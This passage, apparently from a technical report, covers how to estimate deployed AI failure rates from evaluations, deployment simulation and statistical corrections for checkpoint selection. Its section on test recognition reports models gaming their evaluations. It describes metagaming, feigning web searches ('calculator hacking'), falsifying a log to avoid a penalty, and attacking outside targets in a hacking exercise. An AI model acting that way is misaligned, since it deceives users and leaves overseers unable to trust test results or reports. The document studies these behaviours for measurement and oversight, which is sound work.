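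| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

In seven of the nine categories with both figures, the failure rate on the challenging prompts is about 60 to 1,200 times the ordinary rate. The prompts are difficult by design, because a random sample of 500 replies from GPT-5.4 would have contained only one or two failures across all nine categories, too few to guide any improvement.

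The ratios vary too much for a developer to divide every score by the same number. On the challenging prompts, the failure rate for graphic violence is more than twice that for sexual content, but in use sexual content failures are eight times as common as graphic violence failures. In the last two categories, the challenging prompts underestimate the failure rate instead, because the model passed all of them and still failed in use. The extremism set is also small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on it that move in steps of about 1.9 points, which implies about 53 prompts. Passing all of them cannot rule out a 5% failure rate even on prompts of that kind.

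### Reweighting the categories

A developer who knows roughly what users ask for can correct for part of the difference in prompts. If $w_c$ is the share of real requests in category $c$, and $f_c$ is the failure rate measured on the evaluation prompts in that category, the reweighted estimate is

$$\hat D=\sum_c w_c f_c$$

Suppose the team's 500 prompts and 10 failures divide as follows, and a sample of real traffic supplies the shares:

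| Kind of request | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real use | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 200 | 8 | 4% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Plainly harmful | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2 |
| Sensitive but usually legitimate | 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.5% | 45 |
| Everything else | 0 | unknown | unknown | 95% | unknown |

The three tested categories contribute 51 failures per 100,000 requests, or 0.051%, about a fortieth of the original 2%. Jailbreaks caused eight of the ten failures in the evaluation but account for only a twelfth of this estimate.

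The new figure estimates something closer to the deployment failure rate, but much less precisely. Most of it comes from one failure among 100 sensitive prompts. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate on those prompts runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so they could contribute anywhere from 1 to about 245 failures per 100,000. The standard error of the whole estimate is 88% of its value, compared with 31% for the original estimate of 2%.

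The estimate also leaves out the 95% of requests that the evaluation never sampled. If the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, they add 95 failures per 100,000 requests overall and almost triple the total. Safety teams have little reason to test requests that look harmless, but even a tiny failure rate on those requests can produce more failures than all the kinds of requests the teams did test.

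Finally, reweighting assumes that the evaluation prompts in a category are as hard as the real ones. OpenAI designed its challenging prompts to be harder. For extremism, no weight could turn the evaluation failure rate of zero into the 4.6 per 100,000 observed in deployment. Williams and colleagues therefore used a different conversion as a baseline. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithms of the evaluation and deployment rates across three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's deployment rate. For nonviolent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, a sixteenth of the actual rate.

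### Replaying real conversations

A random sample of real conversations needs no weights, since each kind of request already appears in its natural proportion. Williams and colleagues built their method, deployment simulation, on this idea:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the old reply and everything after it.
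2. Have the candidate model write a new reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of bad behavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader in each category, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

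The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were kinds of unacceptable content or harmful handling of vulnerable users. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing web search results, but one was for remarks about being tested.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They improved the simulation afterwards and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

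### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. This is a large improvement over the challenging prompts, which can overstate the failure rate a thousandfold.

The method also did well at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common with a new model, provided the change was large. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging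 prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well as a simpler forecast that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favors it, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

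The forecasts also tended to be too low, which matters more for honesty than the typical size of the error. Adding up the nine categories that Williams and colleagues compared across all three releases gives these totals per 100,000 replies:

| Model | Forecast | Observed after release | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 182 | 233 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 141 | 225 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 274 | 24% |

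Three releases are too few to establish a permanent bias, but a developer who had published these totals as failure rates would have understated the true rate each time.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

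OpenAI has since changed the simulation. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. But because of the changes, nobody could fairly score the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

Forecasts and results on challenging prompts can still conflict. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on challenging sexual prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, but the simulation predicted a 40% rise in such failures in ordinary use, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Both could be right, because a model can improve on hard cases while getting worse on easy ones, which are far more common.

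None of these comparisons tests the graders. The same automated grader judged the replies before and after release, so any consistent mistake affects both rates and goes unnoticed. For rare behavior, such mistakes could account for most of the measured rate. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 false cases per 100,000, more than twice the observed rate for extremism.

### Deployments that a replay cannot represent

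Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, the coding product Codex and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. People who use temporary chats or refuse to share their data may well ask for different things, so a developer could not assume that the measured rates hold for them.

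Each simulation also stops after one reply. Conversations with the old model do not show how users would follow up on a new model's partial answers, or how they would learn over several weeks to get around its refusals. OpenAI reports that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments, but those experiments could not measure how users adapt to a new model before its release. A new tool, a world event or the start of a school term can also change what people ask.

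Deployment error also changes over time. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from that model to the next, although some of the variation came from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt. A single deployment error is therefore an average over some period, and an honest report of it has to include that period.

Coding agents are the hardest case, because their behavior depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands. At first, a model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of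 past results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Using public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample a company's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could serve instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to their release in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in production.

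For the three models in the main study, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. With WildChat, the prediction of which of two models would do better was correct 63.9% of the time. This is useful to a regulator who has nothing else, but individual estimates can be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

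Errors were much larger, by a factor of about 37, in the six categories most related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but made estimates of how often models hide their uncertainty much worse.

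An outsider would also struggle to check the forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll knew how accurate the WildChat forecasts were because they could see OpenAI's production data. For another company's models, outsiders won't know the accuracy until the company publishes its own rates.

### When the model recognizes the test

The third part of the gap depends on whether the model can tell that it is being tested and whether it then behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while answering for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how something outside the task will grade or monitor the answer.

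| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Public coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

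The model could identify nearly every traditional evaluation when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but it mentioned an alignment test much less often in its reasoning. Metagaming was more common, and appeared in about three quarters of the runs on tests for cheating. The simulated conversations resembled real ones on all three measures. None of the traditional evaluations was a plain list of harmful requests like the 500 prompts in the running example, so we don't know how recognizable those prompts would be. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations and should be harder to recognize as tests.

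Models can also come to reason more about tests without anyone training them to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, reported that this happened to its o3 model during a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only capability, before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

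Later safety training gave mixed results. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to state its reasoning about the grader. The test score is excellent either way, but only the first explanation gives confidence that the model will behave well in deployment.

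If recognition always improved behavior, a developer could at least put a limit on its effect. Suppose that a share $q$ of test answers come from a model that has recognized the test, and that none of those answers fail. If recognition is unrelated to the difficulty of the prompt, the failure rate in the remaining answers is

$$\frac{\hat R}{1-q}$$

Suppose a model fails on 2% of evaluation prompts but never fails when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes the test in 10% of its answers, its failure rate on the rest is 2.2%. If it recognizes the test in half of them, that rate is 4%. If it recognizes the test in 98% of them, the rate is 100%, and the test gives no protection against failures in deployment.

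Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, and said that low rates of misbehavior were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment. Simulation helps less for coding tasks than it did in chat. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, it found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for the previous model and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and its predecessor received 73. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This suggests that openly recognizing tests does not explain the improvement, but a model could recognize a test without writing it down.

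Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the test overstates the danger, but the institute had not established whether it did. *Metagaming matters* describes another possibility, in which a model correctly recognizes an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. The recognition part of the gap can therefore be positive or negative, and the formula above covers only one of these cases.

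### Rare failures and a million conversations

Suppose the chosen checkpoint passes all 500 fresh prompts. If its true failure rate on such prompts is $p$, the chance of passing all 500 is $(1-p)^{500}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.6%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.6%. This holds only if the team didn't use these prompts to choose the checkpoint, since the best of 20 checkpoints can easily pass them all by luck. A failure rate just under 0.6% would still mean almost 6,000 failures in a million conversations with one such prompt each.

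A much safer model could pass the test and still cause harm. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, it would have a 95% chance of passing all 500 prompts, but would then fail about 100 times in a million conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the team would need to test about 30,000 prompts and see no failures. For a rate of one in a million, it would need about three million.

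Deployment simulation greatly lowers the smallest failure rate that can be detected, but some failures are still too rare to find. In 100,000 replayed conversations, a failure with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The search for unknown kinds of failure is less sensitive, since one odd reply seldom reveals a pattern. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would catch any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, but not rarer ones.

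The most severe failures may be even rarer. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. The correction uses the same reweighting formula, and it can work only if some old conversation could trigger the failure. A model with a new tool may fail in ways that no conversation with its predecessor could have triggered.

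## Procedures that estimate the error of the chosen checkpoint

If a developer uses a sample of conversations to pick the checkpoint with the lowest error out of 20, that checkpoint's error on the sample is misleadingly low, even if the sample perfectly represents real conversations. Several statistical procedures address this bias, and none requires knowing a neural network's degrees of freedom. They differ in how much data and computation they need. Some estimate the error of the released checkpoint, some estimate the error of the rule that chose it, and others give only an upper limit on the checkpoint's failure rate.

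### A fresh test set, used once

The developer first freezes everything that affects the verdicts, including the weights, the system prompt and the grader's instructions. Someone then collects new prompts by the original procedure, and the developer runs the frozen checkpoint on them and counts the failures. The measured failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the checkpoint's true failure rate on such prompts, because nobody could have used the new prompts to choose the checkpoint.

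The safest choice for the margin of error is the exact binomial interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. If the checkpoint fails on $x$ of $n$ prompts, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which $x$ or more would. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size, whereas intervals based on the normal distribution can contain it much less often when failures are rare.

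In the running example, the chosen checkpoint would typically fail on 10 of 500 fresh prompts, which gives an honest but imprecise estimate of 2%, with an interval from 0.96% to 3.65%. Suppose the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. With 500 prompts, the developer can make that claim only if the checkpoint fails at most four times, and a checkpoint with a true rate of 1% would do that only 44% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs about 970 prompts and can allow 12 failures. Showing that one checkpoint fails less often than another takes more prompts. If their true rates are 1% and 2% and each is tested on its own prompts, the developer needs about 2,300 prompts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

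The guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent draws and the results don't influence development. If the team retrains in response to a bad score, it needs new prompts to test the next model. Hu and Tang kept 600 items out of both selection and feedback when they ran 20 rounds of automated improvement. In some runs they scored every candidate on those items, which did no harm because the loop never received the results.

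A developer with few prompts has to decide how many to use for choosing a checkpoint and how many for measuring its error. In 12 new training runs on commonsense questions, Chang and colleagues fixed their checkpoint choices before scoring them on 4,000 independent questions. Using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.87 percentage points. But even with 1,024, its advantage over the last checkpoint was only 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22. If safety scores behave similarly, a developer could remove the selection bias with little loss in performance by committing to the last checkpoint in advance, and could then use every prompt to measure its error. This would be a poor policy for a run in which safety gets worse late in training.

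### Splitting the evaluation prompts

A developer who cannot get new prompts can divide the old ones, as Chang and colleagues did in their split-half test. The developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate on a random 250 of the 500 prompts and records its failure rate on the other 250, then repeats both steps for many random splits and averages the recorded rates. This requires no new model runs.

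A developer who splits the prompts only once can release the checkpoint chosen on the first half, and its failure rate on the other half is an unbiased estimate of its true failure rate. The estimate is less precise because it uses only half the prompts. For example, five failures on 250 prompts give an interval from 0.65% to 4.6%.

Averaging over many splits uses all the prompts, but different checkpoints may do best on different splits, and the developer will probably release the one that does best on all 500. The average therefore estimates the expected failure rate of a checkpoint chosen on 250 prompts, which differs slightly from the failure rate of the released model. In the running example the two are equal, and the procedure correctly gives 2% on average. In the earlier variation, where the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the scores a correlation of 0.8, the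 average true rate was 1.59% when choosing on 500 prompts. It is 1.66% when choosing on 250, so the estimate would be 0.07 points too high on average, a small error in the safe direction. Using more splits does not remove the error that arises when the 500 prompts are unusually easy.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a procedure that gives its estimate a margin of error. SIREN takes a fixed list of candidates and a pool of items that played no part in producing them. It splits the pool 10 times and replaces the single winner of each split with weights that favor the better candidates. Because the weights are smooth, the intervals can be proved valid in large samples. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on a single winner covered the target 89.8% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while those based on weights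 covered it 93.7% to 96.0%.

The weights also change what the method estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a candidate with score $s$ between 0 and 1 gets a weight proportional to $e^{s}$. In the running example, a checkpoint that passes 99% of the prompts would get only 2% more weight than one that passes 97%. All 20 checkpoints would have a weight of about one twentieth, so the result would be close to their average failure rate. That is the right answer if the checkpoints are equally safe, but otherwise it is the failure rate to expect from a developer who releases a checkpoint almost at random. The method allows weights that favor the top-scoring checkpoint more strongly, but these bring it closer to choosing a single winner, which has problems with ties.

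### Nested cross-validation

Splitting the prompts is enough when the evaluation is separate from the training data. If a developer has only one pool of labeled examples for training, choosing and testing, the standard method is nested cross-validation. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts and sets one aside, then runs an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine for every candidate recipe. The developer picks the best recipe, retrains with it on those nine parts and tests the result on the part set aside. The developer repeats this with each part as the test set and averages the ten results to get the estimate.

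The choice has to be repeated for each split of the data. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) trained a classifier with two adjustable settings on 13 data sets and estimated its error by ten-fold cross-validation in two ways. The first method chose the settings once, using all the data, before the cross-validation. The second chose them again within each fold. The first method gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. The largest difference was 1.19 percentage points, on a breast cancer data set where the second method estimated an error of 27.5%.

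A safety team can make the same mistake even if it splits its prompts correctly. If it used all 500 prompts to tune the system prompt or the threshold of a harmful-content filter, both halves of every split have already influenced the model.

Nested cross-validation is nearly unbiased for the average error of the whole procedure, including training. Like ordinary cross-validation, it does not test the weights the developer will release. It is also expensive. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, count $K^2C+K+1$ training runs for $K$ parts and $C$ recipes. If the 20 checkpoints came from five recipes, ten parts would require 511 runs, or more than $100,000 at the earlier price of $260 a run.

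### Repeating the choice on resampled prompts

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a cheaper method that resamples verdicts instead of retraining models. In the running example, it starts from a table with 500 rows, one per prompt, and 20 columns, one per checkpoint:

1. Draw 500 rows at random with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 184 will not appear at all.
2. Find the checkpoint with the fewest failures in the drawn rows.
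3. Calculate its failure rate on the prompts that were not drawn.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and average. The middle 95% of the results serves as an interval.

Step 2 does not use the prompts in step 3 to choose the checkpoint, so in the running example the average is again 2%. Repeated rows add no information, and a choice made on a resample is about as noisy as one made on 250 different prompts. When the checkpoints really differ, the estimate therefore has the same slight upward bias as repeated splitting.

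In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the uncorrected best score overstated accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points, while the resampling estimate slightly understated it. The resampling estimate's bias differed from that of nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points in the worst case, which occurred with 20 examples. They simulated average accuracies of 60% to 90%, so the results provide little evidence about failure rates near 2%, where the 184 prompts left out would contain fewer than four failures.

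*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a variant, meant to save computation, that draws whole groups of examples instead of single ones. A safety team could use the same idea to keep related prompts together, such as translations of one request.

A more familiar bootstrap correction is too small in the running example. It compares the winner's failure rate on each resample with the same checkpoint's rate on the original 500 prompts, and adds the average shortfall to the lowest original score. It undercorrects because the 20 original scores already differ by chance, and the bootstrap treats those differences as real. With 20 independent and normally distributed scores, the correction averages $1.87/\sqrt2=1.32$ standard errors, whereas the true bias is 1.87. It would raise the expected lowest score from 0.83% to 1.66%, still well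 below the true rate of 2%. A larger evaluation would shrink the bias, but the correction would still miss the same share of it.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that the ordinary bootstrap does not converge to the right answer as the sample grows when the best candidates are tied. They compared many corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and no method was best in every case. Choosing on one half of the data and measuring on the other, then swapping the halves, left the least bias when the treatments were equal or similar, but the uncorrected score did best when one treatment was much better. A developer rarely knows which case applies, but late checkpoints from one run are likely to be close to a tie.

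### The Tibshirani correction

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, offer a formula that needs almost no extra computation. Divide the items into $K$ equal groups. Let $e_k(\hat\theta)$ be the overall winner's error in group $k$, and $e_k(\hat\theta_k)$ the lowest error that any candidate achieves in that group. The estimated bias is

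$$\widehat{\mathrm{Bias}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[e_k(\hat\theta)-e_k(\hat\theta_k)\bigr]$$

Choosing the best checkpoint within each group repeats the original choice on a smaller scale, and the difference in score between the checkpoint chosen overall and the group's own best estimates the selection bias. The developer adds this estimate to the lowest score.

The main example used gene activity to distinguish tumors from healthy tissue. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, but the same model's error on separate test data was 8%. The formula estimated a bias of 2.7 points, for a corrected error of 7.4%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%. The correction was less accurate when the cross-validation groups were very small. In one simulation with no signal and 40 observations split into ten groups, the true error was 50% and the corrected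 error averaged 57.7%.

The correction has a more basic weakness when failures are rare. Suppose the developer divides the 500 prompts into ten groups of 50. Each checkpoint has a 36% chance of passing all 50 prompts in a group, so with 20 independent checkpoints at least one almost certainly will. The lowest error in every group is then zero, so the estimated bias equals the chosen checkpoint's measured rate, and the correction doubles that rate. In the running example it turns 0.93% into 1.86%, which is close to the true rate only by coincidence.

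Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the corrected error always lies between the measured error and twice that error. A chosen checkpoint with no measured failures therefore gets no correction, and the developer would publish a failure rate of zero.

### Limits that hold for every candidate at once

A developer can also keep the score unchanged and widen its margin of error enough to be valid for whichever checkpoint is chosen. The Bonferroni adjustment does this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the candidates. For an overall confidence of 95% with 20 checkpoints, each checkpoint's upper confidence limit may be wrong at most $5\%/20=0.25\%$ of the time. The chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong is then at most 5%, however correlated the scores are, so the chosen checkpoint's limit is also wrong at most 5% of the time.

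As calculated earlier, a checkpoint fixed in advance that passes all 500 prompts has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.6%. If the checkpoint was the best of 20, the limit is

$$1-0.0025^{1/500}=1.2\%$$

Choosing among 20 checkpoints doubles the upper limit on the failure rate that the developer has to report. In the running example, the chosen checkpoint typically fails on five prompts, which gives an adjusted limit of 3.0%. The unadjusted limit would be below the true failure rate for 43% of chosen checkpoints, and the adjusted limit would be below it for about 1%.

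By comparison, 10 failures on 500 fresh prompts give a one-sided limit of 3.4%. The adjustment therefore does about as well here as a new evaluation, and it needs no new prompts. However, it provides only a limit, and the measured rate of 1% is still too low, so an honest report would have to give the 3.0% limit first.

The number of candidates must include every checkpoint that could have been chosen, even those the developer discarded early. In the five-round search described earlier, the developer trained only 100 checkpoints but could have reached about 3.4 million. If the developer fixes all the possible variants without looking at the prompts, a Bonferroni adjustment for 3.4 million candidates is valid. It gives an upper limit of 3.5% on the failure rate of a final checkpoint with no observed failures. This is still useful because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number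 of candidates. But the candidates can't be counted once people read the failures and write new training data in response.

Bonferroni adjusts more than necessary when the checkpoints behave alike; twenty identical checkpoints would need no adjustment. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, estimate from the data how strongly the checkpoints' scores are correlated and adjust only as much as that requires. Their limits reached the intended confidence level in simulations and were at least comparable to those from standard approaches. Methods that resample or reweight the verdicts don't work for a checkpoint with a perfect record. No reweighting of 500 passes produces a failure, so Bonferroni is more dependable for very safe models.

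Another approach calculates the interval conditional on this checkpoint having won. Berman and colleagues note that such intervals can become infinitely long when the leading candidates are close. A hybrid method caps the intervals' length, but it was too conservative in their simulations.

### Testing an update to the chosen checkpoint

Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether a further update improves the chosen model. Chen and Li show that reusing the selection prompts for this comparison can be safe. As in their overlap experiment, the inflated score of the chosen checkpoint (the "parent") biases the comparison against the updated version (the "child").

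The test uses only the prompts on which the two models differ. Let $b$ be the number of repairs, where the parent failed and the child passes, and $c$ the number of regressions, where the parent passed and the child fails. If the child were no better, each difference would be at best a coin toss between a repair and a regression. The p-value is the chance of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin:

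$$p=2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r}$$

The developer adopts the update if $p\le0.05$. This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. Reusing old prompts saves model runs because the parent's verdicts on them are already recorded. With 256 model runs, the developer gets 256 comparisons on old prompts but only 128 on fresh prompts, which both models have to answer. Chen and Li's procedure can also add fresh prompts to the old ones.

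They prove that if the child is no better than the chosen parent, the test adopts it at most 5% of the time. The theorem requires that the prompts be independent draws and that selection and testing use the same pass-or-fail grading. The parent must be the top scorer, with ties broken by a fixed rule. The update's recipe, data and random seed must be fixed independently of the selection prompts. The candidates' verdicts on any one prompt may be correlated in any way.

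The proof considers a prompt on which parent and child differ. If the difference is a repair rather than a regression, the parent failed the prompt, so the parent is less likely to have won the selection. Repairs are therefore no more common among winning parents than they would be without selection. The test adopts the child only when there are many repairs, so selection cannot make a false adoption more likely.

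Independence from the selection prompts is the condition a safety team is most likely to break. Suppose the winner in the running example has five recorded failures, and the team trains it on close copies of those five prompts. The child passes all five and fails no prompt that the winner passed, so $p=1/32=0.031$ and the update passes the test, even if the failure rate on other prompts has not changed. Chen and Li construct a case in which the guarantee fails because the developer used the selection items to pick the child.

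When the team follows the rules, the test has little power because failures are rare. Five repairs with no regressions are enough to pass, but four give $p=0.0625$. In the running example with independent scores, 43% of winners have four or fewer recorded failures, so no update to them could pass on the old prompts alone. Unless it inherited some of its parent's luck, a child with a true failure rate of 1%, half its parent's, would be expected to fail on about five of the 500 prompts, which would look no better than the parent's record.

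Chen and Li tested the procedure on tasks with far more failures. In each trial, they used 256 items to choose the best of three parents and then considered one update. Half the updates came from a recipe meant to help, and half from recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting.

| | Customer-intent classification | Word inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 48 | 64 |
| Helpful recipe: updates adopted, reused and fresh items | 22 of 24 | 26 of 32 |
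| Helpful recipe: updates adopted, fresh items only | 21 of 24 | 28 of 32 |
| Harmful recipes: updates adopted, reused and fresh items | 0 of 24 | 1 of 32 |
| Accuracy, reused and fresh items | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, fresh items only | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy if every update is adopted | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy if no update is adopted | 73.6% | 57.5% |

At the budget used for classification, the first method used only reused items for its comparisons. The one adopted update from a harmful recipe raised accuracy on independent items by 1.9 points. Both methods blocked bad updates well, and neither was clearly more accurate. Reuse had a clearer advantage in 112 earlier trials where the updates were helpful but harder to confirm. It adopted 99 updates and the fresh test adopted 86, for an average accuracy gain of 1.03 points (95% interval 0.31 to 1.75).

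Reuse also allowed earlier stopping. Both methods can stop once no remaining result could change the decision. On the classification task, stopping early avoided an average of 96 of the 256 planned model runs with reuse and 48 with fresh items.

A passing result would show that the child fails less often than its parent, but not how often the child fails, because the parent's true failure rate is unknown and its recorded rate is too low. The developer cannot publish the child's rate on the reused prompts either, because some of the parent's chance advantage on those prompts carries over to the child. In the two main studies, the selected parents scored 1.7 and 2.2 points too high on the selection items, and their children about 0.5 points too high. The 5% guarantee also applies to only one update at a time. Over ten updates that bring no improvement, the chance of adopting at least one could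 reach 40% if the tests were independent.

### The procedures compared with plain Cp

The table shows which sources of error each procedure removes from a published failure rate. For the evaluation-based methods, it assumes that the model never trained on the evaluation prompts. Plain Cp could also account for the choice of the lowest score if the developer added the bootstrap for a minimized Cp, but this would require retraining every candidate many times. A reusable holdout would limit the error from steered training without removing it. Reducing the error in the last column requires different prompts, such as the replayed conversations in deployment simulation.

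| Procedure | Fitting the training labels | Choosing the lowest score | Training steered by the evaluation | Test prompts unlike real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Cp | Yes, for in-sample error under its assumptions | No | No | No |
| Fresh test set, used once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if sampled from real use |
| Splitting the evaluation prompts | Yes | Yes, for the selection rule | No | No |
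| Nested cross-validation | Yes | Yes, for the whole procedure | Only if every step is automated and repeated | No |
| Resampling prompts and repeating the choice | Yes | Yes, for the selection rule | No | No |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani's correction | Yes | Partly, and not at all after a perfect score | No | No |
| Bonferroni limit | Yes | Yes, as an upper limit | Only if all possible checkpoints are fixed in advance | No |
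| Chen and Li's update test | Gives no failure rate | Controls false improvements only | No | No |
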